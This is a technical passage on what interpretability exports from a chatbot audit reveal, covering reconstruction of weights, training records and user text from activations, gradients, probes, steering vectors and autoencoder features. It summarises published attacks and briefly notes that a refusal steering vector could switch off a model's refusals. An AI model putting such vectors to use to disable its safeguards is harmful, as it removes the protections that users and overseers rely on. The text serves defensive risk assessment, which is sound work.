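| What leaves | What a reader could work out | Vectors needed | Evidence |
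|---|---|---|---|
| One complete activation | The width | 1 | Needs no attack |
| Inputs and outputs of one matrix | The matrix | 4,096 | Algebra |
| Full score vectors | The width, and the final layer up to a linear transformation | Slightly more than 4,096 | Carlini and colleagues, on open and commercial models |
| Full score vectors | The final layer up to a rotation | About 8.4 million | Finlayson and colleagues, on a model of width 64 |
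| Inputs and outputs of a whole layer | The layer's weights | At least 50,000 | A count of unknowns, with no demonstration on a large language model |

A threshold rule sets a minimum number of people behind each figure, because each person is harder to identify in a larger group. But exporting more vectors makes a model's weights easier to recover, because each extra vector gives the reader another equation about the same weights. The custodian therefore has to cap the total number of vectors released.

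Averaging helps with both limits, but for different reasons. For a single matrix, the average of the outputs equals *W* times the average of the inputs, so an averaged input-output pair is as useful for solving for *W* as an original pair. Averaging protects the weights only because there are fewer averages than original vectors. If the auditor sorts her 200 user conversations into groups of ten, each from a different user, and exports one average per group, she meets a threshold of ten and releases 20 vectors instead of 80,000.

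The ceiling is hard to choose. If a custodian allows 10% of the number of vectors needed to determine one matrix, the ceiling at this width is 409 vectors, or about one conversation. The auditor's 200,000 vectors would exceed it by a factor of nearly 500. Her file has only one side of layer 20, so this ceiling is probably far too strict for it. The ceiling makes more sense for score vectors, or for exports that include both sides of a matrix.

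A ceiling just below 4,096 would still be too high. With 2,048 pairs, a reader can calculate the matrix's output for any linear combination of those inputs. If the model mostly uses a small number of directions, as in Khilar's toy model, a reader may learn everything that matters about the matrix from a few vectors. A checker can test for this by computing the singular values of the activations before release. Weights stored at low precision may also need fewer vectors. Each row of a matrix with four-bit weights contains 4,096 × 4 = 16,384 bits, and 1,024 outputs at 16 bits each could hold that much, although finding the weights from so few outputs might be impossible in practice.

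The custodian could instead limit how much of each vector is exported. If the auditor exports only 100 fixed combinations of the 4,096 values, a reader who knows the inputs can learn at most 100 × 4,096 numbers about the matrix, or 2.4% of its size, however many vectors she collects. Likewise, an auditor who needs only the output scores for "yes" and "no" can export them for a million prompts without revealing the model's width, since the attack needs scores for more tokens than the model is wide. Both protections fail if the combinations or tokens can change with each request. A ceiling of 409 vectors also fails after eleven requests if the custodian restarts the count each time.

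## Attribution maps and gradients

The ten heat maps in the auditor's file hold one score per token, about 4,000 numbers in all. That is fewer than in a single activation vector, so a ceiling on vectors would hardly restrict them. But a heat map usually prints its scores over the words, so a map of a user's conversation discloses the conversation, whatever the scores mean. If the auditor removes the words, what a reader can still infer depends on the method used to calculate the scores.

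### What the scores measure

An input gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. For an output *f*(*x*), the score of input entry *x*ᵢ is ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ. In a language model each token enters as a vector, so the gradient has 4,096 numbers per token, which the auditor combines into one score per word. SmoothGrad, a common refinement, averages the gradients computed on several slightly noisy copies of the input.

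Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure what happens when parts of the input are missing. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request with probability 0.1 if it contains neither "kill" nor "Python", 0.1 if it contains only "Python", 0.9 if it contains only "kill", and 0.7 if it contains both. Adding "kill" raises the probability by 0.8 when "Python" is absent and by 0.6 when it is present, so the Shapley value of "kill" is the average, 0.7. The value of "Python" is −0.1. With *n* words, the formula averages over every subset *S* of the other words:

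*s*ᵢ = (1/*n*) × Σ [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

Here C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of subsets of the same size as *S*. The total number of subsets doubles with each extra word, so analysts usually estimate the value from a sample of them.

An attribution graph scores internal components instead of words. Each node is a component, such as a sparse feature, and each edge shows how much one component raised or lowered another on a particular prompt. In a common design, an edge is the first component's activation multiplied by an effective weight, which the auditor calculates from the model's weights. If the export also contains the activations, a reader can recover the effective weight by dividing the edge by the activation. An edge of 6 from a component with activation 3 gives an effective weight of 2. This follows from the formula, but nobody seems to have tested how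 much of a real model a reader could recover this way. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies that attack models through explanations, and none of the explanation types they list is a graph of this kind.

### Explanations that show training records

Influence scores name the training examples that most affected an output. The influence of a training record *x* on an input *y* is the change in the model's loss on *y* when someone retrains the model without *x*:

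influence = loss on *y* without *x* − loss on *y* with *x*

An explanation that lists the five most influential training records discloses those records without any attack. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) requested an explanation for every record in each training set and counted how often the record appeared in its own list. They also tried to reconstruct each training set from scratch by searching for inputs on which the records already found had no influence, so that the explanation had to list a new one.

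| Training set | Records that appeared in their own list of five | The same for a small group | Records reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of dogs and fish | 24% | Birds: 84% | 1,790 of 1,800 |
| Diabetic hospital patients | 63% | Children up to ten: 100% | About 81 of 2,000 |
| Census records | 21% | Asian and Pacific Islanders: 40% | About 92 of 2,000 |

Unusual records were often more exposed, which is the pattern a threshold rule is meant to prevent. One exception was the youngest people in the census data, only 1% of whom appeared in their own lists. The reconstruction attack worked best on the images because each had 2,048 features, while the other records had little more than a hundred.

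The models were simple logistic regressions. As the training set grew, the number of exposed records rose but their share fell. A list of five passages from a language model's training data would still reveal those passages, even though they are a negligible share of the data. An auditor could instead report how many influential passages came from each source, which a checker could treat as an ordinary table of counts. Reporting individual scores without the text is less safe. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that uses a record's influence on itself to infer whether it was in the training data. The attack needs access to the model and its training process, which outsiders lack but an embedded auditor may have.

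### How input gradients expose weights

For a linear model such as *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 5*x*₂, the input gradient is (3, 5) everywhere, so one gradient discloses all the weights.

A small network with ReLU units takes a little more work. Take two inputs and two hidden units:

*f*(*x*) = 3 × max(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, 0) + 2 × max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0)

At the point (2, 1) both units are active, so the gradient is 3 × (1, 2) + 2 × (1, −1) = (5, 4). It is exactly the same at every nearby point, because the same units remain active. At (1, 2) the second unit is off, so the gradient is (3, 6). Subtracting this from the gradient on the other side of the boundary leaves (2, −2), which is the second unit's row of weights, (1, −1), multiplied by its output weight, 2.

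The difference between the two gradients doesn't show which side of the boundary the unit is active on. A network with max(5*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, 0) + 2 × max(*x*₂ − *x*₁, 0) has the same two gradients. The outputs distinguish the two networks, since at (−1, −2) the true network gives 2 and the other gives 0.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, turned this into an algorithm. It draws a random line through the input space and repeatedly halves the search interval until it finds two very close points with different gradients. It does this once for each hidden unit, then solves a set of equations for the missing signs. For a network with *h* hidden units, the algorithm recovers an equivalent network with probability 1 − *δ* from a number of queries of order

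*h* × log(*h* / *δ*)

This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, *d*, whereas an attacker who sees only outputs needs on the order of *d* × *h* queries. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights, and each gradient supplies 784 numbers, so any method needs at least about 100 queries. The algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of that minimum.

For larger image classifiers, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs, and compared it with a copy trained on outputs alone.

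| Model and task | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network, photographs | 100 | 10,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, photographs | About a tenth as many | Not directly comparable with the rows above |

The advantage of using gradients shrank from about a thousandfold to tenfold as the models became more complex. Gradients helped very little when a ResNet-18 network was trained to copy VGG11.

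Charnock and colleagues cite this paper when they warn that activations and gradients could help evaluators recover a frontier model's parameters. The warning is reasonable, but the paper doesn't demonstrate such an attack on a language model. Its algorithm requires the rows of weights to be linearly independent, which is impossible when a layer has more hidden units than inputs, as language model layers usually do. Many language models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their gradients change gradually and no sharp boundary isolates a row. And the algorithm chooses each new input based on the last result, while someone who receives the auditor's file has only the inputs the auditor chose.

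Full gradients still give a reader equations about the weights. Exporting them for all 500 of the auditor's conversations would release another 819 million numbers. A custodian that caps activation vectors should therefore count gradient vectors towards the same limit. One score per word reveals much less, because it compresses 4,096 numbers into one.

### Membership and map scores

Training tends to push a model's decision boundaries away from the records it trains on. Near such a record, a small change in the input barely affects the output, so the entries of the gradient are small. Shokri and colleagues used this to infer whether a record was in the training data, guessing that it was if the variance of the gradient's entries fell below a threshold.

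They ran 100 attacks on each of several datasets. Half the candidate records came from the training set, so guessing would be right half the time. The attack beat guessing on shopping histories and Texas hospital stays. It failed on census records and diabetic patients, where the models performed almost equally well on training and new records. It also failed on photographs because gradient variance differs too much from one image to the next, even though one model classified 97% of its training images correctly and only 29% of other images.

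An attribution map may add nothing to what a reader could already learn. When Shokri and colleagues gave the attacker the model's loss, adding the gradients didn't improve the attack. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same attacker with and without the explanation and reporting the difference. The difference could be larger for a closed chatbot, since its customers may receive neither the loss nor the log-probabilities needed to calculate it.

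SmoothGrad appeared to protect membership, since the attack did no better than guessing on it. The attack also did no better than guessing on LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input. The LIME evidence is weaker because Shokri and colleagues trained each model in those tests on only 1,000 records, and under those conditions the attack failed on the shopping data even with raw gradients. They suspected that both methods seem private because the methods query the model on unrealistic inputs, where its behaviour reveals little about the training data.

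A later attack covered by Oksuz and colleagues alters the parts of an image that a map marks as important and measures how fast the model's confidence falls. On one set of photographs, it reached an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 with seven kinds of map, including SmoothGrad and LIME. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, however, it found only 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images. A version without any map also did much better than older attacks, so the maps account for only part of the improvement.

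### Recovering the input from Shapley values

A map can also expose the input it explains, even if the model never trained on that input. Suppose a bank's model adds half a point to a loan applicant's score for each £1,000 of income, and the Shapley calculation uses a reference income of £30,000. An applicant who earns £42,000 gets a Shapley value for income of 0.5 × (42 − 30) = 6. Anyone who knows the weight and the reference can calculate the exact income from the Shapley value.

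*Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) showed that an attacker can do something similar without knowing the model. The attacker sends made-up applicants to the service, collects their Shapley values, and trains a second model to turn the values back into inputs, much as the translator turns activations back into text. The attacker then applies this second model to a stranger's explanation report, which the stranger might have posted online or the company might have sent to a contractor.

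Luo and colleagues tested their attacks on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, using six real datasets and four types of model. An attacker with 100 queries and some similar data estimated the features with an average error of 10%. An attacker without any background data recovered at least 30% of the features, with an average error of 14%. Luo and colleagues later withdrew a theorem that had motivated the attacks, because its proof contained an error. The experiments didn't depend on the theorem.

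Leaving a sensitive attribute out of a model doesn't always protect it. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study in which attackers inferred race or sex from explanations of models that had never received either attribute. The attack worked because other features correlated with race and sex.

It is unknown how much of this applies to language models. Oksuz and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2026, and the studies in their tables cover attacks on models of images, tabular records, graphs and sensor readings. They call text and language-model explanations "sparsely covered". A loan application has perhaps twenty features with a known order and range, while each position in a conversation could hold any of 100,000 tokens. A single score per position probably can't identify the token, but a reader who can run the model could check a guessed message against the map, as with activations.

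### Why weight gradients reveal text

Training uses a different gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight. An auditor may produce such gradients when fine-tuning the model or calculating influence scores. Researchers have studied these gradients, including those of language models, in federated learning, where hospitals or companies train a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of records.

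Suppose a layer receives the input (2, 3) and produces two outputs, and the loss changes by 4 and 1 per unit of change in those outputs. The gradient for each weight is the input multiplied by the output's error signal:

| | Output 1 (error signal 4) | Output 2 (error signal 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Input entry 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Input entry 3 | 12 | 3 |

Both columns are multiples of the input. If the layer also adds a constant to each output, the gradients for those constants are the error signals themselves, and dividing 8 and 12 by 4 gives the input exactly. *R-CONV* (2024), which describes an attack on image models, uses this calculation and reports that it recovers a single input perfectly if at least one error signal isn't zero.

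With several tokens, each column is a mixture of the tokens' vectors. A reader who has the model's lookup table can test every token in the vocabulary and keep those whose vectors could be part of the mixture. The test stops working when the number of independent token vectors reaches the model's width, because every token then passes. At a width of 4,096, ten conversations of 400 tokens each total 4,000 tokens, just below that limit, so a threshold of ten people would not by itself defeat the test.

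A little noise used to be enough to make this test fail. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a gradual search that adjusts each unknown vector until it fits the mixture as closely as possible. On Gemma-3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, the word overlap between recovered and original text was above 70% with noise of standard deviation up to 0.001. The earlier method recovered almost nothing from such noisy gradients.

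Large batches make recovery harder but don't rule it out. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, attacked models of up to 8 billion parameters using gradients averaged over several texts. Their method builds candidate sentences, then picks the few whose gradients best add up to the observed average. They still recovered some meaningful text when the average covered 128 texts.

These attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights (*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, 2026), so a reader without the weights of a closed chatbot can't run them directly. A custodian should still keep a weight gradient as confidential as the texts used to compute it, particularly if it comes from an open model. The same applies to the difference between a model's weights before and after a short fine-tuning run, because that difference is built from gradients.

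### Coarser maps

An auditor who can't export a full map could offer a less detailed one, such as only the five highest scores. This releases far fewer values, but they may be the most revealing ones. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the features that mattered most to the model were also the easiest to recover. If the five scores come with their words, a checker has to review those words as an excerpt from the conversation.

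Rounding helps only if the steps are large. If the bank rounds the applicant's Shapley value of 6 to the nearest whole number, a reader can still work out that the income is between £41,000 and £43,000. Rounding to the nearest ten widens the range to between £40,000 and £60,000, but may make the explanation useless to the applicant.

Showing an attribution map as an image rounds its scores, but a reader can convert the colours back into approximate numbers. An image with 256 shades rounds each score to one of 256 levels. One of the studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed reported that, for models that classify photographs, the layout of a map can itself help an attacker reconstruct the photograph.

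Noise has given mixed results. In one study in their review, clipping, masking and noise cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. In another, slightly perturbing the maps lowered a copied model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Membership leakage is a risk to people in the training data, while model copying is a risk to the model's owner, so a checker can't use a good result on one as evidence about the other.

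Averaging gradients with SmoothGrad defeated the simple membership attack, but Milli and colleagues found that it gave practically no protection against copying the model. In a purely linear model, every gradient equals the weights, so averaging the gradients still reveals the weights.

Averaging scores over many users is a more promising way to protect them. Suppose the auditor reports each word's average score across the 200 user conversations. This is a table of amounts, with words as cells and users as contributors, so a checker can apply a threshold rule almost unchanged. With a threshold of ten users, "kill" would pass if it appeared in the conversations of forty users, and a surname that only one person typed would be removed. Dominance rules fit less well because scores, like activation values, can be negative.

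## Probe weights and steering vectors

The auditor's lie detector is a regression that predicts whether a reply is a lie from the 4,096 values of an activation. A steering vector for deception is a related output. The auditor computes it by subtracting the average activation of honest replies from the average activation of deceptive ones. Adding this vector to the model's activations while it writes should make the model deceive more, and subtracting it should make the model deceive less. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) applies this technique to audits, using vectors for concepts such as femaleness versus maleness.

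Probe weights and steering vectors each condense hundreds of conversations into a few thousand numbers, so both resemble statistical summaries. How much either one hides about those conversations depends on how the auditor fitted it and what else she releases.

### Two averages, one conversation apart

Write *a*ᵢ for the activation of conversation *i*, and *m*ₙ for the average of the first *n*. The subtraction that revealed one villager's pay then reveals a whole activation:

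*n* × *m*ₙ − (*n* − 1) × *m*ₙ₋₁ = *a*ₙ

Suppose three deceptive conversations have the activations (2, 1), (4, −3) and (0, 5). The average of all three is (2, 1), and the average of the first two is (3, −1). A reader who sees both averages can calculate the third activation, 3 × (2, 1) − 2 × (3, −1) = (0, 5). Apart from rounding, the same calculation works with averages of 10,000 and 9,999 conversations. The reader can then try to recover the conversation's text from its activation.

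A steering vector *v* contains a second average, which protects the conversation a little. If the auditor drops one deceptive conversation and leaves the honest group alone, the honest average cancels out:

*n* × (*v*ₙ − *v*ₙ₋₁) = *a*ₙ − *m*ₙ₋₁

The reader now has the missing activation minus the average of the other deceptive ones, here (0, 5) − (3, −1) = (−3, 6). Anyone who can estimate that average from similar conversations can add it back to recover the missing activation.

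Some researchers rescale the vector to length one, as in *SALT* (2025). A reader then can't recover the original difference by subtracting one published vector from the other, because the original lengths are missing. But that difference must still lie in the plane that the two published vectors span, so the reader can check a guess against that plane, and in 4,096 dimensions few wrong guesses would lie in it.

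### A membership test on steering vectors

A single steering vector can also leak information about the examples used to build it. In *PSA*, Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran what they call the first membership test on steering. They built a vector from about 1,000 questions, each with a hallucinated and a truthful answer, and planted one invented word in a question and another in its answer. Then they prompted the steered model with the first word, generated 100 replies and counted how often the second word appeared.

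| Model | Vector | Wrongly reported as present | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Plain | 4% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | With noise | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Plain | 2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | With noise | 9% | 50% |

The attack's success against plain vectors is surprising, since one question contributes only about a thousandth of the average. Invented words are easier to look for than anything in an ordinary conversation, so the test probably overstates the risk to most users. But the attack used only text from the steered model, and someone who has the vector might do better.

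Goel and colleagues made the noisy vectors by limiting each question's contribution to length one and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every entry. With 1,000 questions and five layers, this gives differential privacy with *ε* = 2. Under that guarantee, an attacker choosing between two equally likely candidates can still guess correctly up to 88% of the time. On Llama, the attacker guessed correctly about 85% of the time.

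The noise lowered the model's MMLU score by about one point, but it may be a bigger problem for an auditor. Across 4,096 entries, noise of this size has a length of about 1.3, while the original vector has a length of at most one. The noisy vector may still steer the model, but an auditor who compared two such vectors would mostly be comparing noise.

### Dominance in a fitted vector

A probe isn't an average, but its weights are also a sum over the training conversations. Suppose the auditor fits a logistic probe with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. She minimises

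Σ lossᵢ + (*λ* / 2) × ‖*w*‖²

where *w* is the weight vector and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Write *y*ᵢ = 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest reply, and *p*ᵢ for the probability of a lie according to the probe. The gradient of each loss is (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) × *a*ᵢ. At the minimum the whole gradient is zero, so

*w* = (1 / *λ*) × Σ (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × *a*ᵢ

Each activation therefore contributes to the probe's weight vector in proportion to the probe's error on it. Conversations that the probe classifies with near certainty add almost nothing, and a few borderline ones can supply most of the vector.

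A checker could treat a conversation's contribution like turnover, defining it as the size of the conversation's error times the length of its activation. The conversation's share would then be its contribution divided by the total. Lengths are never negative, which removes one obstacle to applying dominance rules to activations. In the made-up example below, twelve users supply one conversation each, every activation is a single number, and the fitted weight is 2.

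| Conversation | Activation | Error | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a lie | 1 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 62% |
| B, honest | −1.5 | 0.047 | 0.071 | 37% |
| Ten others | 5 or −5 | 0.00005 each | 0.002 in total | 1% |

The probe meets a threshold of ten because twelve users contribute to it. But users A and B account for 99% of the total, so it fails a (2, 85%) rule. It also fails the *p*% rule at *p* = 10, because the other ten users together contribute 0.002, which is less than 10% of A's contribution (0.012).

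In a real probe, a share near 100% would mean the exported vector is one user's activation, rescaled. Nobody has established how large a share an attacker needs, so the 85% figure from business statistics is supported here only by analogy.

Low shares don't protect a user from a reader who knows the other conversations. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, proved that such a reader can recover the one unknown record exactly from a linear or logistic regression with a constant, whether or not the model overfits. The reader subtracts the known terms from the sum, which leaves the missing record times its error. The equation for the constant gives the error, and dividing by it gives the record. As with averages, a checker should therefore leave the auditor's own conversations out of the calculation.

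Two probes can disclose a conversation even to a reader who knows none of the others. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, trained models with and without one record and compared the coefficients. For linear regression,

*C* × (*β*₊ − *β*₋) = *α* × *x*

where *β*₊ and *β*₋ are the two sets of coefficients, *x* is the deleted record, *α* is a single number and *C* describes how the explanatory variables vary together. They estimated *C* from other people's data and recovered records almost perfectly from income regressions for three US states. Recovery from logistic regressions was less exact. The attack also works on a linear layer trained on top of a fixed network, which is what a probe is, though the attacker would need activations from similar conversations to estimate *C*. An auditor who retrains her detector after one user withdraws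 consent, and exports it again, could expose the very person who withdrew.

### Too many weights for the rule

Some models have activations with 8,192 entries. A probe on such a model, trained on 300 conversations, has

*N* − *K* = 300 − 8,193 = −7,893

residual degrees of freedom, and the usual minimum is 10. Most real probes would fail as well. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors with 1,200 to 30,000 parameters on 100 to 3,000 queries per model. Even with 3,000 queries, any probe with more than 2,990 parameters fails.

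The failure can arguably be ignored, because Ritchie explains the rule as a way to catch an equation presented as a model, such as a line drawn through two people's wages. A ridge penalty stops the probe from fitting its data exactly, so statisticians count fewer effective coefficients. In a penalised linear regression, each independent direction in the data counts as *d*² / (*d*² + *λ*) of a coefficient, where *d* is the direction's singular value and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. The 300 conversations have at most 300 such directions. If *λ* equals *d*² in all of them, each counts as half a coefficient, so the probe has at most 150 effective coefficients and at least 150 degrees of freedom left, and it passes easily.

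But the formula for *w* suggests that the raw count detects a real leak. Suppose a probe has the weights (0.2, −0.2, 0), and a reader suspects that its training data came from three conversations with the activations (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Only one combination of the three gives the weights:

(0.2, −0.2, 0) = 0.1 × (2, 0, 1) − 0.1 × (0, 2, 1) + 0 × (1, 1, 0)

The multipliers show that the auditor trained on the first conversation as a lie and the second as honest, and didn't use the third. With 8,192 weights, a reader could in principle sort up to 8,192 candidates this way, if they included all 300 training conversations and their activations were independent. A regression with ten coefficients and thousands of people gives far too few equations to sort candidates like this.

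*The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) describes a related attack that combines many released regressions to get enough equations to reveal a sensitive attribute. None of the studies in this section tried to sort candidates with a language model's probe, and the auditor's training method might complicate the calculation. The recipient also needs access to the same model to compute the candidates' activations. So a probe that fails the rule is a serious risk if the model is public or the recipient has access to it, and a much smaller one otherwise.

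### Privacy tests on linear classifiers

Attacks on a single linear model have mostly done badly. Bertran and colleagues ran LiRA with 64 shadow models against regressions on the income data, and it did about as well as guessing. Suri, Zhang and Evans attacked a linear classifier that separates odd from even handwritten digits in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024). LiRA reached an AUC of 0.568, and their own attack, which uses the weights, reached 0.542.

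The paper by Suri and colleagues also bears on whether exporting a probe's weights is worse than exporting its scores. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) had argued in *White-box vs Black-box* that an attacker who sees the loss gains nothing from the weights. Suri and colleagues showed that this argument relies on assumptions that don't hold in ordinary training. On a small neural network trained on shopping records, their attack scored 0.703, against 0.644 for LiRA. However, the attack assumes that the attacker knows every other training record, and it does much worse otherwise.

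These results give limited reassurance about probes, because the linear models in both studies had many more training records than coefficients. They would therefore have passed the degrees-of-freedom test that a typical probe fails.

The closest experiment to a probe is in Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*. They trained linear classifiers on the features of a frozen image model and attacked them with LiRA. The attack's advantage, meaning the share of training records it found minus its false-alarm rate, fell roughly in proportion to

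1 / √*S*

where *S* is the number of examples per class. Four times as many examples therefore halve the advantage. Tobaben and colleagues derived the same law from a simplified classifier that stores only the average of each class, and a steering vector is the difference between two such averages.

They then estimated how many examples a two-class model needs before the attack does no better than differential privacy with *ε* = 1 would allow. Under that limit, an attack with a false-alarm rate of 10% finds at most 27% of the training records.

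| Records considered | False-alarm rate | Examples needed per class |
|---|---|---|
| Average record | 10% | 160 |
| Average record | 0.1% | 19,000 |
| Most exposed record | 10% | 7 million |

If language models behave like image models, a detector trained on 150 lies and 150 honest replies would nearly meet the first standard. No realistic audit would meet the last. The figures are partly extrapolations, but they suggest that a minimum of ten conversations per class gives an unusual user very little protection. They also show a gradual decline, which is a reason to train on more conversations but not a reason to choose a particular cut-off, such as ten degrees of freedom.

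### What directions reveal about the model

One direction reveals little about a chatbot's weights beyond the model's width. It shows roughly how one layer represents one concept, using 4,096 numbers, compared with the billions of weights in the model.

Thousands of steering vectors can reveal a weight matrix if they come from both sides of it. As with averaged activations, the vectors form input-output pairs, and at this width 4,096 independent pairs determine the matrix. Vectors from only one side can't do this, but together they show which directions the layer uses most. A custodian that caps activation vectors should count each steering vector towards the cap. A probe's weights are less directly linked to the model's because they also depend on the labels and errors, but custodians should treat a large collection of probes with the same caution.

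A vector is of little use without the model it came from. The 4,096 values in another model's activations generally have different meanings, and an outsider who only sends messages to a closed chatbot can't add anything to its activations. The danger comes from people who can change a model's activations directly. A vector for refusal could help them switch refusals off, and *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for directions that make a model more likely to produce personal data. If a developer built its chatbot from a public model, a vector from the chatbot might also work on the public version.

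*Genesis Steering* (2026) computes steering vectors from the examples on which the developer fine-tuned the model, rather than from an auditor's prompts or users' logs. The contributors to such a vector are the developer's own training records, and the differencing calculation would expose their activations.

An auditor who only needs to show that her detector works can report its accuracy without releasing it. If it classifies 276 of 300 conversations correctly, a checker can treat the 276 successes and 24 errors as an ordinary table of counts. If she later reports 275 of 299, a reader can work out that the detector was right about the missing conversation, but learns nothing about what the user wrote. Other researchers can't test the detector themselves if it isn't released, but the custodian could keep it and run it on conversations they submit.

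## Sparse features, example texts and model comparisons

The auditor's list of fifty labelled features is the only item in her file that a checker can easily read in full. The sparse autoencoder behind it also produces several other kinds of output, some of which disclose much more than a label does.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation *a* into a long list of feature values *z*, most of them zero. The decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of the activation, *â*. Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) used a common design in *PrivacyScalpel*, a study of how models leak personal data:

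*z* = TopK(*E*(*a* − *b*))

*â* = *Dz* + *b*

TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *b* to make the squared error ‖*a* − *â*‖² small. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and a feature fires when its value isn't zero.

In a small example, activations have two entries, and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The rows of *E* are the same three vectors, *b* is zero and *k* is 1. The activation (3, 4) scores 3, 4 and 5 on the three features. Since *k* is 1, only the third feature fires, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Real autoencoders are much larger. Frikha and colleagues, for example, used 65,536 features for one layer of a small language model.

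The auditor could ask to export four different things:

| Export | Example | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary (the directions) | (0.6, 0.8) | The model's width, and directions that the layer uses |
| Firing record | Feature 3 fired at strength 5 on token 12 | With the dictionary, an approximate activation |
| Labels | "Medication amounts" | What the feature responds to, and any name in the label |
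| Example texts | A sentence from a conversation | The sentence |

Some of these are riskier when released together. Anyone with both the dictionary and the firing record can compute *â*, so a custodian that withholds activations should not release both. A reader with the firing record and the labels can't compute *â*, but can follow a conversation from "seizures" to "medication amounts" to "unfair dismissal".

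How much a dictionary alone reveals about users depends on the text it was trained on. Frikha and colleagues trained theirs on about a billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. If the auditor does the same, her users contribute nothing to the dictionary's directions. But Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens reconstruct activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million. Five million tokens is only 12,500 conversations of 400 tokens, so a company could train a dictionary entirely on its customers' logs.

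The auditor's 200 user conversations contain 80,000 tokens, or little more than one activation for each of 65,536 features. A dictionary trained only on these conversations might contain directions close to a single user's activation. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no experiment has confirmed it.

A checker who has approved one dictionary can't assume that a retrained one is equally safe. In one comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature learned from 500 million tokens. The share was 29% for features learned from 50 million tokens.

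### Which features fire, and how strongly

An auditor might offer to delete the strengths from her firing record and export only a list of which features fired on which token. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) tested a similar idea in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*. They studied systems where a phone runs the first part of an image model and sends the activation to a server, often after deleting the smaller values to save bandwidth.

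They split an image classifier partway through, where it produces 8,192 values for a small photograph, and kept the largest 5%. This left 409 values and their positions. In one test they sent only the positions, as a list of ones and zeros, and in another they sent the true values at random positions. A decoder trained on other images then tried to reconstruct the photograph. The first two columns of results give the similarity between the original and the reconstruction, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows how often face-recognition software picked the right person out of 211 from the reconstruction.

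| What the attacker received | Photographs | Faces | Right person picked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 0.559 | 0.840 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, positions and values | 0.435 | 0.754 | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 0.428 | 0.751 | 24.5% |
| Values at random positions | 0.145 | 0.290 | 1.1% |
| Random positions, no values | 0.142 | 0.276 | 0.6% |

The attack worked nearly as well after the values were deleted, but it failed almost completely when the positions were scrambled. In the main test, the decoder may have trained on other pictures of the same people. When Hoefler and colleagues removed that overlap, positions alone still identified the right person 20.8% of the time, about 44 times the rate expected from guessing. Keeping only 2% of the entries lowered the similarity for photographs to 0.349, still far above the result for random positions.

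The choice of attack also mattered. An attacker working from positions alone, with the model but no example images, reached a similarity of only 0.076 on faces. A checker who tried only that attack would have wrongly concluded that the positions were safe. On ordinary photographs, a decoder trained on as few as 100 images did better than this attack.

These results don't show that an auditor's firing record reveals text. The experiments used images, and the positions were entries of the model's own activation, not features from an autoencoder. Both attackers could also run the part of the model that produced the activations. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures* (2024) argues that sparse layers can protect image models because they discard unnecessary information about the input. Hoefler and colleagues' results partly support this, since deleting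 95% of the entries reduced the leak.

An autoencoder, however, is trained to discard as little information as possible. If 64 of 65,536 features fire on each token, there are about 2⁷²⁸ possible patterns, far more than the number of tokens in a vocabulary. Real patterns vary far less, but they could easily identify the token and much of its context. A custodian should therefore treat a token-by-token record of which features fired as confidential, even if it omits activation strengths, until somebody has tried to recover text from such a record.

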